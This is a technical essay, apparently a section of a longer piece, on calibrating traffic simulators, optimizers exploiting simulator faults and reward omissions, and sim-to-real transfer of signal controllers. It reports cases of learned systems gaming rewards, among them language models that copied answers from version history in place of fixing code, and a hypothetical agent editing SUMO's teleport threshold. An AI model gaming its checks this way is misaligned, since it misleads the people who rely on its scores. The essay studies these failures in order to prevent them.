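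Ordinary calibration leaves δ out and treats every mismatch as noise. O'Hagan shows what follows with an example that he and Brynjarsdóttir studied in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). A machine ideally turns each unit of effort into 0.65 units of work, but friction takes a growing share, so an effort of x really yields 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The modeller ignores friction, fits the line βx, and hopes to recover β = 0.65. The estimates, with their standard deviations, come out like this:

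| Observations | Effort between 0.1 and 4 | Effort between 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 ± 0 | 0.529 ± 0 |

More data make the modeller more certain of a wrong value for β. With 91 observations at efforts between 2 and 6, the true value is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed, because β has to account for the friction in that range. Predictions have both problems. The line fitted to 91 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts 3.43 units of work at an effort of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the machine delivers 3.00.

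Putting δ back in helps only partly. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown smooth function and estimate it together with θ. Within the range of the data, predictions are good and improve with more observations. Beyond that range, the data carry no information about δ, so the prediction falls back on the calibrated simulator. θ also stays uncertain however much data is collected, because for any θ there is some δ that makes the sum fit reality perfectly. O'Hagan proposes using outside knowledge about the error, for instance that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort rises. Similarly, a traffic engineer may know that parked vans can only reduce how much traffic a street can carry.

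The rules for how one driver follows another have this problem on a scale of seconds. A driver who brakes harder than the rule predicts will probably still be doing so a tenth of a second later, so a hundred readings from ten seconds of driving contain much less information than a hundred independent observations. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) points out that most probabilistic calibration methods treat the errors as independent, which biases the parameters. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) adds a random acceleration to the driver rule to account for behavior the rule doesn't capture, and in one version this term persists over time.

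### Calibration methods and their limits

Most methods return a single best answer. Least squares, the oldest, picks the parameters that minimise the squared differences between output and measurements. Genetic algorithms are popular in traffic work. For the two entrances and two exits, either method would return a value of x that depended on where the search began.

History matching, which Sung and Tuo describe as an alternative, discards the parameter settings that the measurements make implausible and keeps all the others. In the example it would keep every x from 0 to 100, because the counts are consistent with all of them. The council would learn only that the banned turn affects somewhere between none and all of A's drivers.

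Modellers also make many choices before an algorithm starts. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) argues that "automatic" calibration of motorway models is largely an illusion, because researchers pick the permitted range of each parameter, leave out parameters they consider unimportant and tune the starting conditions from local knowledge. These shortcuts are understandable, since an earlier survey that the paper cites put the labour for one motorway model, including data collection, at 180 to 4,500 hours. But researchers rarely document these choices, so a reader of the finished study can't tell how much of the fit came from the algorithm, or which other solutions would have fitted as well.

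The choice of score matters too. *Calibrating Urban Traffic Simulation from Sparse Road Observations via Genetic Optimization* (Sawyer, Roberts and Matei, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to estimate where jobs are in Greensboro, North Carolina, from official traffic figures for a sample of roads. After 200 rounds, simulated and real traffic had a correlation of about 0.64 to 0.72. The correlation on roads withheld from the search often rose along with the fit on the other roads, but in some cases it fell as that fit improved. Correlation also ignores the overall amount of traffic. The simulated city had only 1,000 inhabitants, which is defensible for finding which roads are busier. An optimizer could not use such a model to set traffic signals, because queues depend on the number of cars.

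### Two million simulated travellers

*Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources* (Bellisardi, Mizzi and colleagues, 2026) shows what calibration can achieve with much better data. It describes a simulator of Emilia-Romagna, the Italian region around Bologna. The team took trips and their timing from mobile-phone records, route preferences from the GPS traces of private cars in one province, and the overall level of traffic from 100 roadside detectors. A simulated Monday has 1.99 million travellers on 3,925 stretches of road. The team compared the simulated traffic with readings from 97 other detectors in the winter of 2020 and from 141 detectors in the summer of 2021, including 60 also used for calibration.

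The simulator's total traffic was within 1% of the measured total in winter and 10% in summer. But its hourly error on single roads was 38% on weekdays and 43% at weekends. That is about the same as the 40% and 41% for a predictor that uses no simulation and gives each road the median traffic of its class and an average daily rhythm. The simulator was clearly better at ranking roads from quiet to busy, with a rank correlation of 0.67 on weekdays, compared with 0.41 for the predictor. It is therefore useful for finding the busiest roads but a poor basis for timing the lights on any one of them.

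In the formula's terms, most of the remaining error is δ and very little is ε. Roads with too much simulated traffic on weekdays also had too much at weekends (a correlation of 0.95), and the errors of winter 2020 reappeared in summer 2021 (0.98). Some of that stability comes from using the same phone data for both seasons. Still, the day-to-day variation in the counts was only about a tenth the size of the error, so averaging over more days would barely reduce the error.

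Bellisardi and colleagues could not establish whether the model had the right people going to the right places. For 72% of the two million simulated travellers, the program draws at least one end of the trip at random. When the team shuffled the recorded destinations among places at similar distances, they couldn't tell the shuffled version from the original using the detector data, as in the puzzle of A, B, C and D. Their formal test had at most an 11% chance of detecting a benefit from the original pairings, well below the 80% they had required, so it doesn't show that the pairings are unimportant.

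The number of trips is also uncertain. The team multiplied the phone-based trips by 1.5 on weekdays to match the detectors, but they warn that this factor has no physical meaning of its own because it trades off against trip length. A car that drives 40 kilometres passes about as many detectors as two cars that drive 20. Simulated travellers cover about 40 kilometres on a Monday, while the recorded trips connect municipalities that are on average 12 kilometres apart in a straight line. Bends in the road explain only part of this difference. If a tenth of commuters began to work from home, a model with too few trips that are too long could predict the total reduction correctly but remove cars from the wrong roads.

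### From ordinary days to interventions

A model needs only the right totals to reproduce an ordinary day, so errors that cancel out do no harm. But an intervention changes only part of the city, and the errors may then stop cancelling. If the city tows the vans, the real obstruction is gone, but the simulator still has the slow driving that stood in for it. Banning the turn from A to C affects only some of the cars in a total that was correct, and the model may have the wrong number of those cars.

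Records of ordinary days can also mislead about cause and effect. Suppose a controller gives a road 30 seconds of green on quiet days, when the queue is five cars, and 45 seconds on busy days, when it is twenty. A statistical model fitted to these records would associate short greens with short queues. But if the optimizer cut the green to 30 seconds on a busy day, the queue might grow to thirty cars. Researchers in causal inference write P(queue | green = 30) for the distribution of queues on days when the controller chose a 30-second green, and P(queue | do(green = 30)) for the distribution if someone set the green to 30 seconds regardless of traffic. The two differ here because traffic influences both the green and the queue.

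A simulator that computes queues from arrivals and departures avoids this mistake. It can still be wrong about how people respond to a change, since on ordinary days they had none to respond to. The Emilia-Romagna program computes its best routes from road types and typical speeds before the simulated day begins, so simulated drivers don't look for a detour when a road jams. Bellisardi and colleagues state that its route formula describes an observed preference and does not model behaviour. Leaving out detours does little harm to an estimate of today's traffic, but it could badly distort the predicted effect of closing a bridge.

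For plans that reach decades ahead, the simulated travel demand has to respond to changes in the city. A trip table adjusted cell by cell describes one year's trips and, as Li and colleagues point out, generally needs an extra rule to predict what happens when a district gains 5,000 residents. A model with a few coefficients already includes such a rule, but a good fit to this year's counts is weak evidence that the rule is correct.

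Past interventions, including accidental ones, are better evidence. If roadworks close the turn from A to C for a day and a counter on the only detour records 60 extra vehicles, then x is about 60. Years of ordinary counts would not have revealed this. But the closure measures only the first day's response, and drivers may choose other routes or destinations once they know the turn is permanently closed.

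## How do optimizers exploit faults in a simulator?

Misspecification does harm even without an optimizer, because it distorts the forecasts for plans an engineer draws up by hand. Simulator exploitation requires a search, in which the optimizer tries so many plans that it finds one whose high score depends on a fault and keeps it because of that score.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, describes a case from 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In some runs, the player moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball. No way of moving does this in the real game. A twin's simulator imitates a city much as those networks imitated Doom.

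### Faults, bad goals and good ideas

A strange plan with an excellent score does not always exploit a fault in the simulator. Suppose three signal plans for a junction all show record-low delays. The first leaves the side road on red for an hour, and its delay looks low only because the simulator deletes cars that wait there too long. The second never gives pedestrians a green light, which would make cars move faster at the real junction too. The third splits the main road's long green into two short ones, which would also reduce delays at the real junction.

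The deleted cars come from a simulator fault, which may be in the physics or the software. The missing pedestrians are a reward omission, because the simulator predicts the traffic correctly but the optimizer maximizes a number that leaves out something people care about. The split green is a valid solution that nobody had thought of.

Two questions separate these cases. The first is whether the street would respond to the actions as the simulator did. To test this, an engineer can replay the actions from a script, find where the gain arises and change the simulator feature behind it, or run the policy in a second simulator. If the gain survives, the second question is whether anything outside the reward got worse, such as the longest wait or the number of crashes.

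| | Does the gain survive in a corrected simulator? | Does something outside the reward get worse? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator fault | No | Possibly | Correct the simulator |
| Reward omission | Yes | Yes | Change the reward or add a limit |
| Valid solution | Yes | No | None |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends similar checks, including testing whether a scripted policy can reproduce behaviour that looks impossible, and advises logging real measures of the task separately from the reward. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) shows why the separate log matters. An early version of its simulated road users scored well on speed although most of the vehicles it steered had stalled, which the researchers discovered by also counting the vehicles that moved less than 0.1 metres per step.

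A city that only compares predicted with measured reward will not detect that the reward leaves something out. If the reward counts only car delays, a signal plan with no pedestrian green would cut them on the street just as it did in the simulator, so the comparison would show no sim-to-real gap.

Strange solutions deserve the test too, because some are useful. Kheterpal, Parvate and colleagues used *Flow*, a tool that connects SUMO to reinforcement learning, to simulate 41 human drivers and one car with a learned policy on a two-lane ring road 230 metres long. The car learned to switch lanes rapidly so that nobody could pass, which weakened the stop-and-go waves and raised the average speed from 2.83 to 3.11 metres per second. The physical effect is plausible, because police drivers do the same thing, called a traffic break, when they clear the road around an accident. It is less clear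 whether other drivers would tolerate it from an unmarked car, and the reward can't be used to judge that because it measured only speed.

Whether an exploit counts as a fault in the simulator or an omission from the reward sometimes depends on how researchers choose to fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe learned players of the strategy game StarCraft II that left the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, which raised the reward. This counts as a simulator fault because the researchers changed the boundary, but it would have counted as an omission from the reward if they had added a penalty for leaving.

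### Cars that vanish from the queue

Simulated traffic sometimes locks up, for example when two cars trying to swap lanes block each other indefinitely. To keep the simulation running, SUMO removes a car that has stood at the front of a queue at a junction for more than 300 seconds and puts it back on the next free road along its route. SUMO's documentation calls this teleporting. If the next road has no space, the car goes into a buffer outside the network, where it advances along its route at the average speed of each road until it finds a gap. Other cars can't detect it there. SUMO's default rules should prevent collisions, but if one happens, the program teleports the car behind by default.

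This can make a delay score too low, as an invented example shows. Twelve cars wait on a side road, and 1,440 cars use the main road over the next hour. Plan A never gives the side road a green. On a real street where drivers obey the signal, the twelve cars would wait the full hour, for a total of 12 car-hours of delay. In SUMO, the front car vanishes after 300 seconds. The next car moves up, which resets its count, and vanishes about 300 seconds later. The twelve waits therefore range from 300 to 3,600 seconds in steps of about 300, for a total of about 6.5 car-hours.

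Plan B gives the side road a short green in every cycle. The twelve cars wait about a minute each and every driver on the main road loses 20 seconds, for a total delay of 8.2 car-hours both in SUMO and on the street. The optimizer picks plan A because its delay in SUMO is only 6.5 car-hours, but on the street plan A causes 46% more delay than plan B.

The distortion also depends on which output file the score comes from. SUMO's averages for each road count teleports, but its record of vehicle positions omits cars while they are teleporting. A user can switch teleporting off, but a deadlock that real drivers would resolve in seconds may then block a road for the rest of the run. Leaving it on, counting the teleports, and rejecting any plan that causes more of them than the city's current timings do is probably safer.

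Grid models can contain a similar loophole. Public map data are imprecise, so a model built from them may have no solution under strict limits even though the real grid works. The program in *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) therefore loosens the limits step by step until the equations solve. One late step cuts demand to 70% of generating capacity, and the last removes essentially every limit that prevents a solution. An optimizer that compared plans only by cost could favour one that solved after the program had dropped the line limits. The program reports how far it loosened the limits, so a user can discard such results. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can repair grid calculations that fail to solve, prevents this by restricting the models to adjusting generator voltages, switching voltage-support equipment and changing transformer settings,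 all within the limits of the devices.

### Brakes outside the policy's control

SUMO enforces its safe speed even when an outside program commands a higher one, unless the user turns this check off. *Reward Redesign*, a page of notes from a small project on a ring road, describes how this affects learning. The project tried Q-learning, a version of it with a deep neural network, and PPO, which adjusts a policy directly in small steps. All three learned some form of a policy of accelerating all the time.

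In a test run of 4,872 steps, SUMO overrode the commanded speed in 4,829, or 99.1%. The policy commanded an acceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared at nearly every step, while the car's actual acceleration ranged from −2.4 to 1.6. The average correction was 0.17 metres per second. Accelerating at 1.5 for one step of a tenth of a second adds 0.15, so a typical correction cancelled the whole commanded increase in speed.

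The reward explains the result. SUMO carried out the policy's unnecessary braking commands, which lowered the reward, but it overrode dangerous acceleration commands by braking, so the reward stayed reasonable. Without such an override, the policy would drive a car into the vehicle ahead, though it might be a crude but workable design for a car with automatic braking as good as SUMO's.

The project then switched off SUMO's checks and added its own emergency brake and a penalty for crashing. The car still crashed, because the brake checked only a tenth of a second ahead and crashing raised the total reward. The car lost about 0.5 points per step, or 2,500 over a full run of 5,000 steps. A crash subtracted 1 point and ended the run, so crashing at step 100 left the car about 2,400 points better off than completing the run.

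The proposed fix is to turn SUMO's checks back on and rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for a crash. The learner then loses reward when a run ends early, so it no longer gains by crashing. Kheterpal and colleagues apply the same principle in Flow. They keep rewards non-negative and end the run at a crash, because a large crash penalty makes it hard for the learner to learn anything except how to avoid crashes.

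However, rescaling the reward is unlikely to stop policies from relying on SUMO's brakes. If all runs have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward and dividing by another constant doesn't change how policies rank, so a policy that always accelerates would rank as high as before. A more direct remedy is to penalize the policy each time the simulator overrides it.

### Five versions of a cruise controller

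The CIRCLES project used that remedy, among others. Its researchers trained cruise controllers to smooth stop-and-go waves on a motorway near Nashville, where they later ran the fifth version on 100 cars. In the training simulator, the lead car replays speeds recorded on the motorway, the automated car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the automated car. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) records what went wrong with each version and what the researchers changed next.

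| Version | Main changes | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward penalizes the automated car's fuel use and squared acceleration | Cars crash to avoid penalties and open large gaps |
| 2 | Adds one point per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits; the policy observes the limits | Crashes and large gaps continue; most controllers worsen fuel economy |
| 3 | Counts the fuel use of all 25 cars; looks further ahead; the policy observes the leader's earlier speeds | No crashes or stopping; miles per gallon rise 20% for all cars and 27% for the automated one; gap stays at the allowed maximum |
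| 4 | Adds a small penalty for large gaps and a target speed from a central planner | Reasonable gaps; gains of 23% and 27% |
| 5 | Policy adjusts the car's built-in cruise control and no longer observes the distance ahead; reward penalizes departures from the target speed | Reasonable gaps; gain of 23% for all cars |

In version 1, every step carried a penalty and a crash ended the penalties, as in the ring-road project. This is a fault in how the simulator ends a run, because time continues after a real crash. The large gaps came from an omission in the reward. Hanging far back may well save fuel on a real road, but the people behind won't accept the gap for long. Jang and colleagues note that if fuel is the only concern, the best solution is to stop.

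The extra point per step in version 2 should have made it worthwhile to keep driving, but the crashes continued, perhaps because the penalties could still add up to more than one point. Version 3 ended the crashes, but it changed the fuel measure, the horizon and the observations together, so it's unclear which change was responsible. Counting the cars behind also stopped controllers from saving fuel for the automated car without saving any for the traffic as a whole, as some had in version 2.

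A fixed rule also brakes the car when the gap becomes too small and accelerates it when the gap becomes too large. The final acceleration-based design penalized the policy whenever this rule intervened, to discourage reliance on the rule for braking. Even so, version 3 settled at the largest gap the rule allowed. Optimizers often end up at a limit like this, so exactly where designers set the limit matters a great deal.

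A realistic fuel model of one car has jumps where the gears shift, and an optimizer can save simulated fuel by varying the speed around those jumps. The savings might be real for that car, but traffic includes many kinds of car with different gearboxes. The CIRCLES team therefore used a less detailed, smoothed model in which steady driving uses the least fuel.

### Rewards that leave something out

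Designers often choose an imperfect reward because the obvious one is hard to learn from. Schumacher, Medeiros Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, tried to train a signal controller in SUMO to minimize carbon dioxide emissions. Rewarding low emissions directly was inefficient, since emissions also depend on things the signal doesn't control. Combinations of other rewards were sensitive to the weights chosen, and some worked in one traffic scenario but less well in another.

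A simpler loophole can arise in the reward for a heating or cooling controller. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller that sets a valve in a building every five minutes. Its reward penalizes uncomfortable temperatures and energy use above a target. The designers gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because with one the controller could earn reward by keeping the valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable. The comfort penalty reaches its maximum when the temperature is 2°C off, so a large enough bonus would outweigh it however cold the rooms got.

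On a power grid, the omission can be harder to see. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) compares policies on 500 load patterns that were not used in training. One policy was rewarded for keeping lines and generators within their limits, and others were also rewarded for damping, which is how quickly oscillations in the grid die out. The policy without the damping reward still showed some damping, but only as a side effect of the grid's own behaviour. The policies with that reward achieved much more, mainly by adjusting voltages, as grid operators would expect. That agreement is some evidence that the solution is valid, though the evidence comes from the same kind of simulator.

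### Do stronger optimizers find more faults?

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how learners exploit faulty rewards. They built four simulated tasks, gave the learner a flawed reward in each, and varied its capability by changing the size of its neural network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable learners often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true goal. In some cases the true score dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

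In one simulated motorway merge, the true goal included short commutes, but the flawed reward counted average speed. Small networks let the controlled cars merge. Larger ones learned to stop them on the ramp, because merging cars slow down the more numerous cars on the motorway. In an invented example with 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second if the ramp car merges. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 22 and the average rises to about 21, even though the stopped car never finishes its trip. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses a version of this merge to test remedies.

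Because of the thresholds, testing a reward on a small network first can be misleading. The optimizer may behave well in the pilot only because it can't find the loophole.

The dungeon game NetHack provides similar evidence for faults in the environment. A learner had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues recount that one system succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, mostly without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another creature looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the program that checked for success. Earlier methods had not found this strategy. The researchers suspected that their system found it because better exploration had led it to rarer parts of the game.

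More capable optimizers don't always exploit faults more. A learner in Minecraft used a glitch in the game's recipe book to collect reward for tools it had not made. A version whose training focused more on the opening minutes of human play made real tools, which let it earn larger rewards later. Exploitation also doesn't require much capability, since even basic Q-learning found the always-accelerate policy. Strong optimizers probably reach faults that weak ones miss, but better knowledge of the task can also make the intended solution easier to find.

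Language models now write signal-control programs, so the search covers whole rules instead of only numbers. In *SignalClaw* (2026), a model rewrites the best program so far, SUMO scores the new versions, and the winner starts the next round. Before scoring, the system checks only that the code runs and returns a number, so a program that scored well because SUMO teleports stuck vehicles would pass. *EvolveSignal* (2025) tested its programs at one intersection and leaves criteria such as safety and fairness to later work. *EvoSignal* (2026) states that its rules still need evaluation across the traffic conditions they are meant for. One advantage of these systems over neural networks is that an engineer can read the winning program and may notice a rule that gives the side road too little green time.

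Language models have already exploited their training environments in ordinary software tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that some models asked to repair or write code instead retrieved the finished answer from the project's version history or copied it from a leftover folder.

The designers then deleted those copies and protected the test files from changes. Similarly, a signal-writing agent with access to SUMO's settings could alter the teleporting threshold instead of improving the signals, so it should not have access to the settings or the scoring code.

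### Can designers patch the faults one by one?

Fixing one fault, as by deleting the leaked answers, often exposes another. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated teams that learned to play hide-and-seek in a world of movable walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders first won by carrying a wall away across the endless floor. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to ride on boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at just the right angle.

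Designers only need to fix the faults that let a plan outscore the best plan that exploits no fault. Suppose that plan scores 8 points, and three faults let other plans score 30, 20 and 5. After the first fault is patched, the optimizer switches from the 30-point plan to the 20-point plan. After the second is patched, it picks the 8-point plan, and the third fault doesn't affect the result. In practice, nobody has a full list of the faults or knows what the best plan would score without them, so a plausible winner after two patches may still depend on a third fault. A stronger optimizer may also find a fault that the earlier search missed.

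Detecting exploits automatically helps to some extent. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) examined 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. Countermeasures reduced the frequency of exploitation by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions. Shihab expects a smaller reduction in practice, because false alarms cause problems, conditions change, and learners adapt to the detector.

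Designers can also restrict what the optimizer controls, so that it has fewer ways to go wrong. Versions 1 to 4 of the CIRCLES controller could command any acceleration within a range. Version 5 can only choose a speed setting and one of three following gaps, which the car's own cruise control then follows. Despite this restriction, the simulated gain in fuel economy for all cars remained at 23%.

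## How much does a traffic controller lose outside its simulator, and what recovers it?

A signal policy that exploits no fault in its simulator can still do badly elsewhere, because it has learned to depend on details such as sensor range and how soon a light changes. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing such details one at a time. When sensors at a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, were limited to 100 metres, average travel time rose from about two minutes to 39 minutes, and only 81 vehicles got through in an hour. With a filter that estimated the true readings under the same limit, travel time stayed at about two minutes and 1,373 vehicles got through.

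### A second simulator in place of the city

Al Rafi and colleagues trained their policies in CityFlow, a fast traffic simulator, and then ran them in SUMO, a second simulator that stood in for the real city. They used ten road networks from five places: Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. For each place, they used a single junction and a larger network with up to 16 signals. Both simulators had the same roads, demand and signal settings, and after calibration a policy's average travel time differed between them by 0.3 to 19 seconds. Any much larger loss therefore comes from the changes the researchers made next.

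The gaps between the simulator and the city fall into four groups, one for each part of the decision problem. In an observation gap, the policy has to work with noisy readings, dead detectors or short-range sensors. In an action gap, the signal carries out a command late, or not at all because the city's signal rules forbid the change. In a transition gap, drivers keep longer distances and accelerate more slowly, as they might in rain or snow. In a reward gap, the training reward leaves out something that matters to the city, such as emissions.

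The researchers tested 18 correction methods on two learned controllers across 33 settings, for 3,760 runs in all. One controller is DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The other is PressLight, whose reward depends on the difference between the queues before and after the junction. Every correction method starts from the same trained policy and may use up to 300 more hours of simulated traffic, at most 100 of them in SUMO.

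With this design, researchers can trace a loss to its cause, which they can rarely do in a road trial, but they can't estimate how much a real city would lose. SUMO uses the same road map and demand as CityFlow, so the tests leave out errors in either. They also leave out pedestrians. Apart from four settings that combine sensor faults, each setting introduces only one problem.

### What direct transfer loses

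The table gives the median extra travel time for DQN, in seconds per trip, over all networks and settings, calculated from the benchmark's full results. Direct transfer means using the trained policy without correction. For scale, average travel times in CityFlow ranged from 30 to 355 seconds.

| What changed | Loss with direct transfer | Loss after correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands take effect 20 to 60 seconds late | 466 | 60 | Predict the traffic at that later moment |
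| Sensors reach only 10 to 100 metres | 322 | 54 | Reconstruct the true readings |
| Several sensor faults at once | 252 | 74 | Reconstruct the true readings |
| Noisy sensors | 102 | 30 | Reconstruct the true readings |
| Different driving, rain or snow | 76 | 43 | Estimate how drivers behave |
| Dead sensors | 69 | 138 | Reconstruct the true readings |
| Some signal changes forbidden | 61 | 28 | Train on random rules and add a safety guard |

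Late commands did the most harm, but prediction removed most of it. Dead sensors did much less harm, but correcting for them doubled that harm. The size of a loss is therefore a poor predictor of how much of it a city can recover.

The corrected figures are probably a little too good, because each is based on a method's five best checkpoints, chosen by their results in SUMO, while direct transfer had a single run. This selection inflates the results, just as picking the best-scoring plan does. Al Rafi and colleagues call the selection rule deliberately generous, since a loss that remains under it would also appear under a stricter one.

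In the unchanged simulator, DQN beat a fixed-time signal, which gives each phase 30 seconds in turn regardless of traffic, on all ten networks. With sensor problems, uncorrected DQN was slower than the fixed-time signal in 92 of 160 cases, and DQN with reconstructed readings was still slower in 73. Most cities already use better timings than this, so a learned controller with poor sensors could easily make their traffic worse.

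Controllers tended to lose the most performance on congested networks. Suppose a junction can serve 1,000 cars an hour and a bad policy cuts that to 800. The junction can still handle 500 arrivals an hour, but at 900 the queue grows by 100 cars every hour. In the benchmark, the largest losses were on the two Bullhead City networks and the smallest at the single junction in Ingolstadt, where traffic was lightest and some corrections made things worse. The pattern is rough, partly because the researchers ranked congestion by travel time, which also depends on trip length. Tempe's single junction ranked second in congestion but lost relatively little.

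Some of the damage also depends on the particular trained policy. DQN's largest loss in every row of the table was at Bullhead City's single junction, where it lost 251 to 1,331 seconds to sensor noise and PressLight lost only 7 to 25. On the larger Bullhead City network, PressLight lost about 1,900 to 2,100 seconds to noise, while DQN lost 120 to 435. Every run used the same random seed, and each combination of network and controller had only one starting policy, so another training run might have produced a more robust one.

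### Domain randomization

Domain randomization prepares a policy for an unknown city by training it in many altered versions of the simulator. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of parameters ξ, such as how hard drivers brake, from a range that the designers chose. The policy trains in that version for the episode, and then the program draws again. If Ĵ_ξ(π) is the score of policy π in version ξ, the objective is the average over the draws:

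max_π E_ξ[Ĵ_ξ(π)]

The benchmark's domain randomization draws five numbers for driving behaviour: the time drivers keep behind the car in front, the gap at a standstill, acceleration, braking and vehicle length. Acceleration has a mean of 2.63 metres per second squared and a standard deviation of 1.36. In SUMO's snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1.5. Because each number is drawn independently, cars accelerate and brake that weakly in only about one training hour in 200. Even so, domain randomization cut DQN's loss in snow at Tempe's single junction from 1,036 to 101 seconds.

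Domain randomization trains a policy on many versions of the simulator. If the policy's only input is the current readings, it can't adapt to each version, so it has to use behaviour that works tolerably in all of them. That can perform worse than the original policy. On Hangzhou's larger network with a mild mix of sensor faults, domain randomization raised DQN's loss from 270 to 367 seconds but cut PressLight's from 173 to 106.

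### Worst-case and pessimistic objectives

The best policy on average depends on how often each version comes up. Take two invented policies with these delays, in seconds per trip:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Policy B | 50 | 55 | 65 |

In a city where 80% of days are dry, 15% rainy and 5% snowy, A averages 44 seconds and B 51.5. If the designers instead train on equal shares of the three kinds of weather, A averages 60 and B 56.7, so the optimizer picks B.

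A robust objective drops the averaging and maximizes the score in the worst version from a chosen set Ξ:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} Ĵ_ξ(π)

The optimizer picks B, whose worst delay is 65 seconds instead of 90. In this city, B adds 7.5 seconds (17%) to the average trip to save 25 seconds on snowy days. The added delay depends heavily on which versions of the city are in the set. A single implausible version, such as a city permanently covered in ice, can make the optimizer choose a policy that is slow all year.

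A pessimistic objective uses one model but lowers its score wherever the model is uncertain:

max_π E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − λu(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for an action in a given state, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. Let P(π) be the total penalty for a policy, and suppose it is at least as large as the error in that policy's score. Then the winner π̂ satisfies, for every other policy π:

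J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − P(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − P(π) ≥ J(π) − 2P(π)

A city has plenty of data about its current timings, so the penalty on them is small, and the winning timings can't be much worse. The guarantee fails if u is too small. This can happen because designers often get u by comparing several models fitted to the same data, and those models may share an error.

Penalizing uncertain predictions also rejects some good but unfamiliar plans. In the earlier example of 200 signal plans, the best familiar plan had a predicted saving of 7.9 points with a standard error of 1, and the best unusual plan had 21.4 with a standard error of 8. Subtracting twice the standard error leaves 5.9 and 5.4, so the optimizer picks the familiar plan. That is the right choice on average, but the optimizer would make the same choice if the unusual plan really saved 10 points.

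None of the 18 methods in Sim2Signal uses a worst-case or pessimistic objective, so its results can't show how much either objective would increase average travel time at a real junction.

### Estimating how drivers changed

A program can try to identify which simulator settings resemble the real system, instead of preparing the policy for all of them. It runs the simulator with many parameter settings and records summary figures on how traffic changes from one state to the next. A neural network learns from these runs which parameters are likely for a given set of figures. The program then gives the network figures from the real system, draws parameters from the distribution it predicts, and trains the policy with them for an episode. More real data come in after every episode and improve the estimate.

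This is domain randomization, except that each setting ξ is drawn from p(ξ | D), its probability given the real data D, instead of from a range the designers guessed.

In the benchmark, using estimated parameters reduced the loss only slightly more than domain randomization did. The median loss for DQN from changed driving was 76 seconds with direct transfer, about 46 with domain randomization and 43 with estimated parameters. Misspecification may be one reason. The SUMO settings also delay each driver's start by 0.25 to 0.75 seconds. This delay is not among the five parameters, so their estimates have to compensate for it, much as calibration slowed the simulated drivers to account for parked vans.

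Estimation also used 100 hours of traffic in SUMO, while domain randomization used none. In a city, a policy still in training would have to control live traffic for those 100 hours, which seems too much for a gain of three seconds.

### Grounded action transformation

Grounded action transformation (GAT) leaves the simulator's parameters alone and alters the actions. Josiah Hanna and colleagues developed it for robots. It needs two learned models. A forward model f, trained on real data, predicts the state that follows an action in the real system. An inverse model g, trained in the simulator, finds the action that takes the simulator from one state to another. When the policy picks action a in state s, the simulator carries out a different one:

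â = g(s, f(s, a))

Suppose the policy selects a switch that the city's rules forbid, so the real light stays green. The forward model has learned to predict the state that follows when the light stays green. The inverse model identifies "keep" as the action that leads to that state, so the simulator keeps the light green. The policy then learns that selecting this switch has no effect.

The same trick helps less when drivers behave differently, because a traffic light has only a few actions to choose from, while a robot's motor can push slightly less hard. At the junction from the earlier example, suppose twelve cars are waiting on the green road. In the simulator, keeping the green leaves ten after one step and switching leaves thirteen. In the rain, when two cars leave per step instead of three, keeping the green leaves eleven. Neither action gives eleven in the simulator, so the inverse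 model returns "keep" as the nearest match, and the simulator still predicts ten cars instead of eleven.

This may explain GAT's uneven results. For DQN, GAT cut the median loss caused by forbidden signal changes from 61 to 37 seconds, but the median loss caused by changed driving was 73 seconds, almost the same as with direct transfer.

An uncertainty-aware version, UGAT, also estimates the uncertainty of the forward model's predictions. When the uncertainty exceeds a limit, the simulator carries out the policy's original action, so the policy doesn't train on a bad prediction. UGAT's median loss from changed driving was 58 seconds.

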